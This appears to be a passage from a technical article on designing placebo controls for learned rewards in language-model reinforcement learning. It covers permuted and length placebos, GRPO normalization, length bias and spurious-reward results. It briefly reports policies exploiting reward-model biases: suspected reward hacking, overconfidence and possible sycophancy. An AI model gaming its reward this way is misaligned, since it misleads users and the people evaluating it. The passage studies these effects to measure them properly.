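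Yoking matched the rewards, but the copies still behaved differently. The copies with control pressed B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while the yoked copies did so in only 634. Another set of copies practised the answers given by the copies with control, without receiving the rewards for each play. They gained 3.35 points over copies that had done no reward learning, almost as much as the 3.81 points gained by the copies with control. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from practising those answers.

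Schulz removed this difference in a second experiment by writing all the answers in advance. In each batch of eight plays, two had the answer "B, then A", and each copy received exactly two rewards. One copy always received them for those two plays, and the other received them for two plays drawn at random. The copy rewarded for "B, then A" later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average.

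The second copy's rewards were in effect permuted. The first copy's rewards contained no judgement of quality either, because the experimenter had chosen "B, then A". The gap may therefore reflect consistency alone. Schulz leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that follow the answers or only a steady push in one direction. The starting model had already learned to answer "B, then A", so the direction wasn't entirely arbitrary.

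Permuting the learned rewards keeps the same set of values but removes their consistent direction along with their content, so a learned reward may beat a permuted one merely because it keeps pushing the same way. To test this, the experimenter needs another placebo that has a consistent direction, such as an untrained network. The experimenter can still match its strength exactly by sorting the learned values in each group and giving the highest to the response that the untrained network ranks first, the next highest to the one it ranks second, and so on.

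For a learned reward, yoking means recording the auxiliary values in the learned-reward run and replaying them in the placebo run. This preserves changes over time that permutation can miss. As a policy learns to satisfy a reward, the spread of its scores may shrink. A placebo run that permutes the scores of its own responses wouldn't show that change, because its policy never learns to satisfy the reward. However, replayed values may not fit the new groups. If six responses agreed with the majority in the learned-reward run and only four do in the placebo run, two of the recorded values have no matching response.

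Schulz also suggests randomly reassigning rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run, to see whether later learning slows in proportion. The same design would work for testing the gain from a learned reward. If the reward's content causes the gain, the gain should shrink steadily as the share of prompts with reassigned rewards grows.

### Equal weights do not give equal strength

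Giving the learned reward and the placebo the same λ doesn't make them equally strong, at least under GRPO. For example, four responses might have auxiliary terms, already multiplied by λ, of +0.02, −0.02, +0.02 and −0.02. In a mixed group, two of the responses have a base reward of 1 and two have 0, while in a unanimous group all four have 1.

| Response | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
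| Auxiliary term | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| **Mixed group:** base reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage without the auxiliary term | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage with it | 1.04 | 0.96 | −0.96 | −1.04 |
| **Unanimous group:** base reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage without the auxiliary term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage with it | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the mixed group, the total rewards are 1.02, 0.98, 0.02 and −0.02. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5004, so the first advantage is 0.52 / 0.5004 = 1.04. The auxiliary term has changed it by 0.04. In the unanimous group, the total rewards are 1.02, 0.98, 1.02 and 0.98. Their standard deviation is only 0.02, and dividing by it turns ±0.02 into ±1. The same auxiliary term is 25 times as strong. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter's code uses the sample version, which gives about ±0.87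 in the unanimous group.)

A smaller λ barely helps. Gwak and Ritter derive the advantage in a unanimous group, where b̄ is the mean of the auxiliary terms, s_b is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

A_i = λ(b_i − b̄) / (λ s_b + ε) = (b_i − b̄) / (s_b + ε/λ)

Their code sets ε to 0.000001. With s_b at 0.2, the advantage halves only when λ falls to 0.000005. Well above that value, λ cancels almost completely, although it still matters in mixed groups.

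This cancellation occurs in groups where every attempt failed, and it explains why a smaller weight on the prediction reward didn't save Wang's household agents. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of about ±7 to ±9, with no trend. The advantages could be this far beyond ±1 because Wang's code normalized over every step of every attempt in a group, up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. The agents also received a penalty for invalid actions, which varied within the same groups. According to Wang's algebra, λ can matter only when that penalty and the prediction reward vary by similar amounts.

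An auxiliary reward can therefore make the policy learn from prompts that the no-auxiliary arm ignores. *SCOPE-RL* defines a useful measure of this, the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. With a base reward of 1 or 0, this measure excludes every prompt on which all the responses succeed or all fail. Almost any auxiliary reward that varies brings those prompts back at full strength. A null reward can't control for this effect because it is constant.

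It also makes the no-auxiliary arm easy to spoil. Some code can't accept a weight of zero and substitutes a small number such as 0.00001. By the formula above, with s_b at 0.2, a varying auxiliary reward with that weight would keep two-thirds of its strength in a unanimous group. The no-auxiliary arm should skip the auxiliary term altogether.

### When a permuted reward is too disruptive

A permuted reward has the same spread as the learned reward, but it can distort the base reward more. Suppose the base rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the learned reward agrees with them, adding 0.5 to the good responses and subtracting 0.5 from the bad ones. The totals are 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as without the learned reward.

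Permuting the auxiliary values to +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 changes the totals to 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the advantages to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The second response no longer gets credit for being good, and the third is no longer penalized for being bad. The learned reward will probably beat this placebo, even though it adds nothing to the base reward.

Permuting only among responses with the same base reward avoids the problem. In the example, this leaves the auxiliary values where they were, so the two arms are identical and the measured effect of content is zero, as it should be. Gwak and Ritter's formula already does this because all the responses in M have the same base reward. If the base reward is a continuous score, an experimenter can sort the responses into a few bands by base reward and permute within each band. The comparison then measures what information the learned reward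 adds to the base reward, which is usually what someone adding a second reward wants to know.

### Spread acts as a learning rate without group normalization

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the others, with no division by the standard deviation. In the unanimous group above, a response with a total of 1.02 has an advantage of 1.02 − 0.993 = 0.027. In the mixed group, the auxiliary term also changes each advantage by 0.027. The weight λ therefore has the same effect on the advantages in both groups, and halving it halves that effect.

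Under RLOO, doubling a reward's spread doubles the advantages, which acts like a larger learning rate. An optimizer such as Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, can partly offset a uniform increase, but the reward still gains weight relative to the KL penalty. The coding of the base reward also matters. In Gwak and Ritter's study, the arm without an auxiliary reward used base rewards of 0 and 1, while the other arms used −1 and +1. Group normalization makes these codings equivalent, but under RLOO the second would double every advantage.

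Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when spreads don't match. They did 54 training runs with RLOO, using the placebo and each of eight edited reward models to train the same six starting policies. They mainly wanted to know whether they could forecast a policy's response before training. Their forecast for a feature, such as the number of headers, was its covariance with the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. They left out two edits that had made responses run to the length limit. For the other six edits, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies in 20 cases. It was correct in all 20, and it explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

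The spreads of those six reward models ranged from 0.97 to 1.56 times the placebo's. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment from three starting policies, rescaling every reward model to match the placebo's spread at the start. In the three arms with the largest original spreads, responses had been 134 tokens longer than the placebo's on average. After rescaling, they were 68 tokens longer. Part of that reduction arose because the new placebo's responses were 15 to 22 tokens longer than before. After adjusting for this, mismatched spread would account for roughly a third of the original difference in length.

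In every run, the researchers also scored the responses with the original, unedited reward model and two stronger ones, and tracked the gap between the original's score and the average of the other two. A wide gap suggests that responses score well because of errors in the original model. Early in training, their forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, meaning the order had largely reversed. After rescaling to equal spreads, the correlations were 1.00 and −0.60, so unequal strength doesn't explain the reversal.

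In a later test, the same researchers compared an increase in the reward for formatting with an equally large cut. They cancelled the first runs before looking at any results, because the cut had 1.35 times the spread of the increase. In the version they kept, both changes had 1.04 times the placebo's spread.

Rewards that match in strength at the start of training can diverge later. In that test, at the strongest KL penalty, the incentive to remove formatting had grown to 2.08 times its original size by step 400, while the incentive to add formatting had fallen to 0.68 times. The spread within groups is therefore worth recording in both arms throughout training, so that the placebo can be corrected if it drifts.

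### Controls that have the same information

A learned reward may beat every placebo and still be needlessly complicated. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) planned controls for this possibility in *IncentRL*. Their agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The extra reward penalizes the KL divergence between a distribution computed from the agent's distance to the goal and a preferred distribution. They chose both distributions by hand, so the setup involves no human preferences or learned reward.

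With the penalty, agents succeeded 98% of the time after two million training steps, compared with 90.5% without it. These are averages over three seeds, with no measure of uncertainty. They also don't show what caused the difference, because the penalty both gives the agent information about its distance from the goal and lowers its reward at every step. Before weighting, the penalty is 2.76 even at the goal and approaches 6.91 far away. Even a constant penalty per step can affect behavior, because an agent can avoid it by finishing sooner.

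Wu and colleagues have designed a six-arm experiment to separate these explanations, but its results are pending.

| Planned arm | Extra reward at each step | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | None | The gain from any extra reward |
| Constant cost | The same small charge | Whether pressure to finish early is enough |
| Direct distance | A charge proportional to distance | Whether the KL formula improves on plain distance |
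| Potential-based | A payment for progress toward the goal | Whether guidance helps when it can't change which policy is best |
| Full KL | The original penalty, rescaled | The method itself |
| Centred KL | The same penalty minus its constant part | Whether the method needs the constant |

The main comparison is between the full KL penalty and plain distance. Both contain the same information about the goal, so plain distance isn't a placebo. The comparison tests whether the more elaborate reward uses that information better. The equivalent for a preference reward is a simple score that captures much of what the reward model has learned, such as a formula using a few visible features of the response.

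The plan also shows why a placebo shouldn't have its own tuned weight. Wu and colleagues will choose the weights of the full KL and distance penalties separately, from the same five values, which include zero. This is fair because both methods might work. But if an experimenter tuned a harmful placebo this way, the best weight would be zero, and the placebo arm would become a second no-auxiliary arm. A placebo should take the learned reward's weight, just as the centred arm in this plan takes the weight chosen for the full penalty.

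### Choosing a construction

For GRPO, the best default is to permute the learned values within each prompt's group, among responses with equal or similar base rewards, using a new permutation at every step. This matches the learned reward's strength in both mixed and unanimous groups without tuning. If the budget allows another arm, it should be a placebo with a consistent direction, preferably one that assigns the learned values to responses in the order an untrained network ranks them. The same choices suit RLOO, where keeping the exact values also preserves the effective learning rate.

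PPO often samples only one response per prompt, so there is no group of responses within which to permute rewards. The experimenter can sample several responses per prompt in all arms, or use a reward model retrained on shuffled labels, which can score single responses. The retrained model's scores must have the same spread as the real reward model's scores among responses to the same prompt. Matching the spread over the whole dataset isn't enough, because much of that spread may come from differences between prompts.

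In DPO, a learned reward affects training through the choice of preference pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had nine reward models each score 16 responses per prompt, built a preference dataset from each model's scores, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO. People then judged the results. A placebo for any of the nine reward models would randomly permute its 16 scores within each prompt and build the pairs by the same rule. The score gaps would stay the same, but the choice of responses and the order within each pair would be random.

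The learned arm then trains on responses with extreme scores, while the placebo arm trains on ordinary ones, and this difference in texts may itself affect the results. A placebo that keeps the learned arm's pairs but randomly chooses which response counts as preferred holds the texts fixed, so it tests only the direction of the preference. Gwak and Ritter's random control used new pairs of correct responses, with each pair in random order. To reduce the effect of the different texts, they first fine-tuned one model on the responses from all the arms' pairs and started every DPO run from it.

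For best-of-N selection, the placebo can simply pick one of the N responses at random, since picking the highest permuted score or the highest fresh noise value has the same effect. Its strength doesn't need to be matched, because only the order of the scores matters. The expected result is the average quality of the N responses, which the experimenter can calculate without making any random picks. A constant score also works, provided the code breaks ties at random instead of always taking the first response.

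This comparison takes less compute than the training runs but can't replace them. When Gwak and Ritter chose among correct solutions, an AI judge rated the confidence score's choices above random ones, by a net 13.2 percentage points for the smaller model. UID-Conj's choices did worse than random, by 7.7 points. Yet in both of their offline training methods, DPO and weighted fine-tuning, the models trained with UID-Conj had higher average accuracy than those trained with the confidence score.

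## Rule out length

A learned reward often makes a policy write longer responses, but a permuted reward has no tendency to do so because it gives long and short responses the same average score. When the learned reward does increase length, the difference between the learned-reward arm and the placebo arm (L − P) includes any effect of the extra length. Ruling this out requires a second placebo that also changes length.

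### Three ways length produces a false effect

One way length can affect results is through the learned reward itself. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that 59.78% of the preferred responses in its test set were longer than the rejected ones, so always picking the longer response would be right almost 60% of the time. The six reward models tested were right 56% to 64% of the time. When the researchers blanked out the prompts or swapped them for unrelated ones, accuracy stayed between 56% and 65%. The models' accuracy therefore did not depend on whether a response answered the question, although it could have come from fluency or formatting as well as length.

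Debiasing leaves much of the correlation between reward and length in place. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores had a 0.533 correlation with length, and the best debiasing method tested lowered it only to 0.468. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations with length of 0.27 to 0.37 even for reward models whose training was supposed to prevent length bias.

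The second route is the training loss, which standard GRPO averages over each response's tokens. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 400, both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer gets a penalty of 0.01, while each token of the long one gets 0.0025. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

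Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models wrote longer outputs when their training included incorrect responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in a related method, GSPO, where it made responses shorter. Weighting every token in a group equally doesn't fully solve the problem, because the balance between rewarded and penalized responses then depends on which are longer, according to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026).

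DPO has a similar problem because it adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, and a longer response has more terms to raise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the gradient encourages verbosity if the preferred responses are usually longer. A variant called SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead.

These effects may remain in L − P even though every arm uses the same loss. Under a permuted reward, long and short responses are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the auxiliary term's effects on length mostly average out, but they may accumulate under a learned reward.

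The third route is through the evaluator. A judge that favours long answers inflates L − P whenever the learned-reward arm produces longer answers. Two studies from 2026 differ on how common such judges are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 language-model judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

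*Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that the disagreement arises partly because the direction of length bias varies by model. Given a response and an expanded version of it, three of its five judges favoured the longer one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned toward the shorter one. When the longer response was also more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. Experimenters should test their own judge on padded copies of ordinary responses before trusting it to compare arms of different lengths.

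### The length-only experiment

The classic experiment on this question is from 2023. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, with labels based on upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated labels). One arm used a learned reward model. Another used only a formula with a target length T:

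R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / T − 1|

A response of the target length earns a reward of 1, and one that is 50% shorter or longer earns 0.5. The researchers set the target length, T, to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model. The table shows each method's win rate against a single response from the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

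| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the experiment found no clear advantage for the learned reward over a length target on any dataset.

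However, longer output can't be the whole reason the length-only reward worked. On WebGPT, the policy trained on it averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy away from repetitive padding and made it reach the target length by adding description. Without the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD policies wrote longer responses but won fewer comparisons. A length placebo can therefore improve a model, and a learned reward that only matches it may still be useful.

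The experiment has two limits as a placebo control. The length formula replaced the entire reward, so no base reward remained in either arm. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may have had their own length preferences.

### Newer reward models depend on length less

The reward models of Singhal and colleagues gave scores whose average correlation with length, among responses to the same prompt, was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of correlation in *Reward Bias Substitution* for four recent reward models on AlpacaEval prompts and found values between −0.06 and 0.13. These values are much lower, though the prompts and policies were different.

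Training results support the same conclusion. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward model, which raised its average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0 and its average output from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. When training also included a brevity bonus, given only to responses the reward model favoured, the model scored 32.3 and averaged 2,845 tokens, a quarter fewer than before training. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, kept nearly all of its gain with shorter outputs.

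This is good evidence against the length explanation, but the token counts include the model's private reasoning, which judges don't normally read. The visible answers could have grown while the reasoning shrank. The gain was also uneven, with Qwen's creative-writing score rising from 16.5 to 48.2 and its instruction-following score falling.

### Measure the correlation within prompts

To test whether length is a plausible explanation, an experimenter can sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, subtract the prompt's average length and reward from each response's values, and correlate the resulting length and reward differences. Without the subtraction, the pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts, which the policy doesn't choose.

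The pooled and within-prompt correlations between reward and length can move in opposite directions. Lamparth and colleagues tested a calibration method that fits a curve of reward against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it from the rewards. Averaged over five reward models, the size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

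The measurement needs repeating during training because the policy's responses change. It also can't show why reward and length are correlated. The reward model may score longer answers higher regardless of quality, or better answers to these prompts may need more words.

### Build the length placebo and split the reward

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, all with the same base reward. The second row of the table gives their learned auxiliary scores, which have a correlation of 0.8 with length.

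| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Learned reward | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Length placebo | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Part predicted by length | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Residual | −0.6 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0.6 |

The length placebo keeps the learned values but assigns them in order of length, so the longest response gets the highest value. (If the learned reward favours short responses, the order should be reversed.) This is the sorting method for placebos with a consistent direction, but it uses length instead of an untrained network's ranking. Here the placebo differs from the learned reward only in swapping the scores of B and C. If the learned-reward arm beats the length-placebo arm, the advantage must come from judgements like this one, where the reward model's ranking departed from the length order.

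A length placebo usually rewards length more strongly than the learned reward does. In the example, its correlation with length is 1.0 instead of 0.8, which is tolerable. But with a recent reward model whose correlation is 0.1, the placebo policy would probably write far more than the learned-reward policy, and could lose just because its answers were too long. One remedy is to rank responses by length plus enough random noise to match the learned reward's correlation with length. The experimenter should then check that the two policies write similar amounts.

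The last two rows subtract the learned reward's average of 5 and split the remainder into a part predicted by length and a residual. A straight line fitted to the four points, rising by 1.6 for every 100 tokens, gives the length part, and the residual is what is left. One arm trains on the base reward plus the length part, and another on the base reward plus the residual. If the residual arm does as well as the full learned reward, the length preference wasn't needed for that result. If only the length arm does, the rest of the learned reward contributed little.

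The line should be fitted to many prompts together rather than to each group separately, because in a group of two it passes through both points and leaves no residual. A straight line can also miss a curved relationship, such as a reward that rises with length up to 300 tokens and then falls.

The residual is also weaker than the learned reward, with a standard deviation 0.6 times as large. In a group like this one, where the base rewards are equal, GRPO's normalization would scale the residual up by a factor of 1.67 to full strength, while RLOO would leave it weak. Either way, the gains from the two arms need not add up to the gain from the full reward.

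The most serious problem is that length can be part of real quality. The learned reward ranks D first, but the residual ranks B first. If D is longer because it includes a step that B leaves out, the residual discards much of the credit for that step. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning with a rubric-based reward raised a model's accuracy from 22.8% to 24.6% and made its reasoning and answers much longer. When the researchers suspected reward hacking and added a length penalty, accuracy fell to 20.91%, lower than before the reinforcement learning. So if a residual arm fails, the reward model may have learned only about length, or the split may have removed useful information. Cai and colleagues also point out that when a prompt asks for a particular length, a correct judgement has to depend on length.

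### Compare outputs of similar length

Comparing the finished policies' outputs at equal lengths takes less work than changing the training. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward-model score had improved within each bin. The improvement within bins was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. WebGPT responses had grown so much that few bins contained outputs from both before and after training. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept responses shorter, the WebGPT share rose to 15%.

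Comparing outputs of the same length can mislead because training changed the lengths. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and both policies answer 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. The placebo policy always writes 100 tokens, while the learned-reward policy writes 100 on easy prompts and 300 on hard ones. Among 100-token outputs, the learned-reward policy scores 90% and the placebo policy 70%, even though they are equally accurate on both kinds of prompt.

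Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this error but leaves others. For example, a policy that usually writes 300 tokens may write 100 only when it has made a mistake or refused to answer. The comparison is a useful check on the length placebo but can't replace it.

Sometimes the outputs need no adjustment for length. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy trained with the new reward model beat the baseline by an average of 12.92 points across four judges while writing shorter responses. A bias toward long answers therefore can't explain the gain, though a bias toward short ones could have contributed to it.

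### Reward bias substitution

Controlling length can also change other features of the responses. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each of three values of λ and tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Penalty λ | 0 | 4 | 8 |
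|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policies also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: when a penalty stops the policy from gaining reward through one feature, the policy learns to gain it through another that the reward model also scores highly. Their explanation is that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and that a length penalty encourages the policy to drop its hedges.

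The harm is clearer than its cause. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, with 0.15 of that from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these responses. With λ at 8, a response lost 4 points for an extra 50 tokens, and a penalty that strong might damage a policy whatever it measured. An arm that shuffled the same penalties among the responses would have helped to separate these explanations.

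Even so, matching two arms on length doesn't match them on everything else. A learned-reward policy could beat a length placebo because it sounds more certain or uses more lists. A residual arm has the same problem as the penalty, since taking length out of the reward may make the policy sound more confident. Length can also correlate with other features. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length placebo might therefore change how often a policy flatters its users.

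In practice, experimenters should measure several features of the trained policies' own outputs in every arm, including at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. If the arms differ in confidence as well as length, the experimenter can build the placebo by ranking responses on a formula that combines both. Each added feature makes the control stricter but also increases the risk of counting real quality as bias.

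### Change the length and keep the content

The regression line in the four-response example can't separate padding from useful detail, because real responses rarely differ in only one of them. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to create responses that do, by rewriting existing ones to change either the length or the meaning while keeping the other the same. A classifier then checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

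The first kind of rewrite directly tests for length bias. If a reward model prefers A to B but switches to B when A is shortened without losing content, it probably preferred A for its length. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the choice, and 47.43% of 49,861 pairs did. They had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer, so the figure for ordinary preference data is probably lower.

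They then retrained a reward model on the rewritten pairs and used it for PPO. The new policy's responses were 45% shorter than those of the policy trained with the original reward model. The win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.45% to 32.55%, or from 18.97% to 37.18% after a statistical adjustment for length.

On RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%, the reward model scored 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is also close to guessing. Retraining seems to have removed a preference for length without adding much detectable ability to judge content. The policy may have improved mainly because it was no longer rewarded for writing too much. A placebo reward model, retrained on the same texts with shuffled labels, would test that.

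The rewrites could also improve the split between length and residual. An experimenter can score each response and a padded copy of it to measure how much the padding adds. If it adds 0.5 points per 100 tokens in the four-response example, then only 0.5 of the 1.6-point slope is a preference for length itself. Subtracting only that part leaves A, B, C and D with −2.25, 1.25, −1.25 and 2.25, so D stays in first place and keeps most of the credit for its extra detail. This estimate assumes that the padding changes only length, but obvious filler may lower a reward model's score for other reasons, and a rewrite that adds even a little information changes the content.

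## Account for gains from rewards that carry no information

A length placebo can improve a model because longer answers are sometimes better. In some experiments, policies have also improved by 20 points or more with random rewards, which is harder to explain. An experimenter who sees a gain like this in the placebo arm needs to know where it came from before deciding what the learned reward contributed.

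### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO move the weights by R ∇log π(y), averaged over the sampled responses. R is the reward, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more probable. If R is independent of y, the expected move is zero:

E[R ∇log π(y)] = E[R] · E[∇log π(y)]

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first line follows from independence. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

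Under GRPO, the normalized reward replaces R. Its average is also zero, because every response in a group has the same chance of each reward. The common version of GRPO averages over a response's tokens, and the second line no longer holds when we divide by length. The product is still zero, however, because the first factor is zero.

The result applies to the average first update after the policy has sampled its responses. Clipping is one reason later updates can depart from it. PPO and GRPO often take several updates from one batch, and after the first, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. The loss therefore uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio drops below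 0.8. A token that starts at 90% can fall to its lower limit of 72% but can't reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Clipping can therefore limit decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not increases, so random rewards may make those tokens even more likely.

Random updates also change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. If a policy picks each of two answers half the time, a step to either 60/40 or 40/60 lowers entropy, although neither answer becomes more likely on average. If the policy already strongly favors one answer, random updates raise entropy on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* puts the threshold, for two answers and no clipping, at a probability of about 82% for the more likely answer.

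The KL penalty doesn't depend on the rewards. It is zero at the start of training and later pulls the policy back toward its starting point, so it can limit drift only after something else has caused it.

The last reason is chance. A run may contain only a few hundred updates, too few for random pushes to cancel completely, and their effects on accuracy need not be symmetric. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. Mao and colleagues used coin-toss rewards to train one such model, an OLMo-2 checkpoint, on synthetic arithmetic problems. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of the model's training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

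A placebo added to a base reward also has an effect that doesn't average out, because it sometimes hides the difference between good and bad responses. With base rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and auxiliary values of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 assigned at random, a good response's average advantage falls from 1 to 0.64. This slows learning from the base reward, so it would tend to lower a placebo arm's score.

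### The spurious-reward result

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on five rewards. Each run used one reward alone, with no base reward. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
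|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Reward probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 16 responses receive no reward, and those groups produce no update. When the probability was zero, so that the reward was constant, performance did not change.

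The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the rewards that didn't use the answer key changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The gains also depended on the model. Under random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse, although correct rewards did improve the OLMo2 models.

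Most other evidence fits the zero-expectation argument better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of rewards from faulty checkers. A checker that accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones is equivalent to a coin toss, and the theory covered in the review predicts that a policy trained on its rewards will only drift. Two of the studies tested rewards with no net information, and neither found any learning. One added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks, and the other reversed the rewards for half of its mathematics questions.

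### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged the batch for each update to include all the sampled responses, or sampled fewer responses so that one update used them all. The last two methods make only one update per set of sampled responses, so the ratio that clipping limits stays at 1. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping and produced no robust gain without it over 650 steps. But results without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some runs improved.

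*Exploration vs Exploitation* repeated the experiment in December 2025 with the same model, training problems and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. These runs had no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain the gains either.

The paper also calculates that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because the ordinary part is random and mostly cancels over many responses, whereas a correction that always pushed in the same direction would add up. Its total could match that of the ordinary part after about 300 responses (17 squared), a small fraction of a training run.

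The repeated runs are better evidence. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and in some without it, so clipping isn't necessary for the gain, though it could still contribute in some setups. Entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it, so a fall in entropy can't be the general explanation either.

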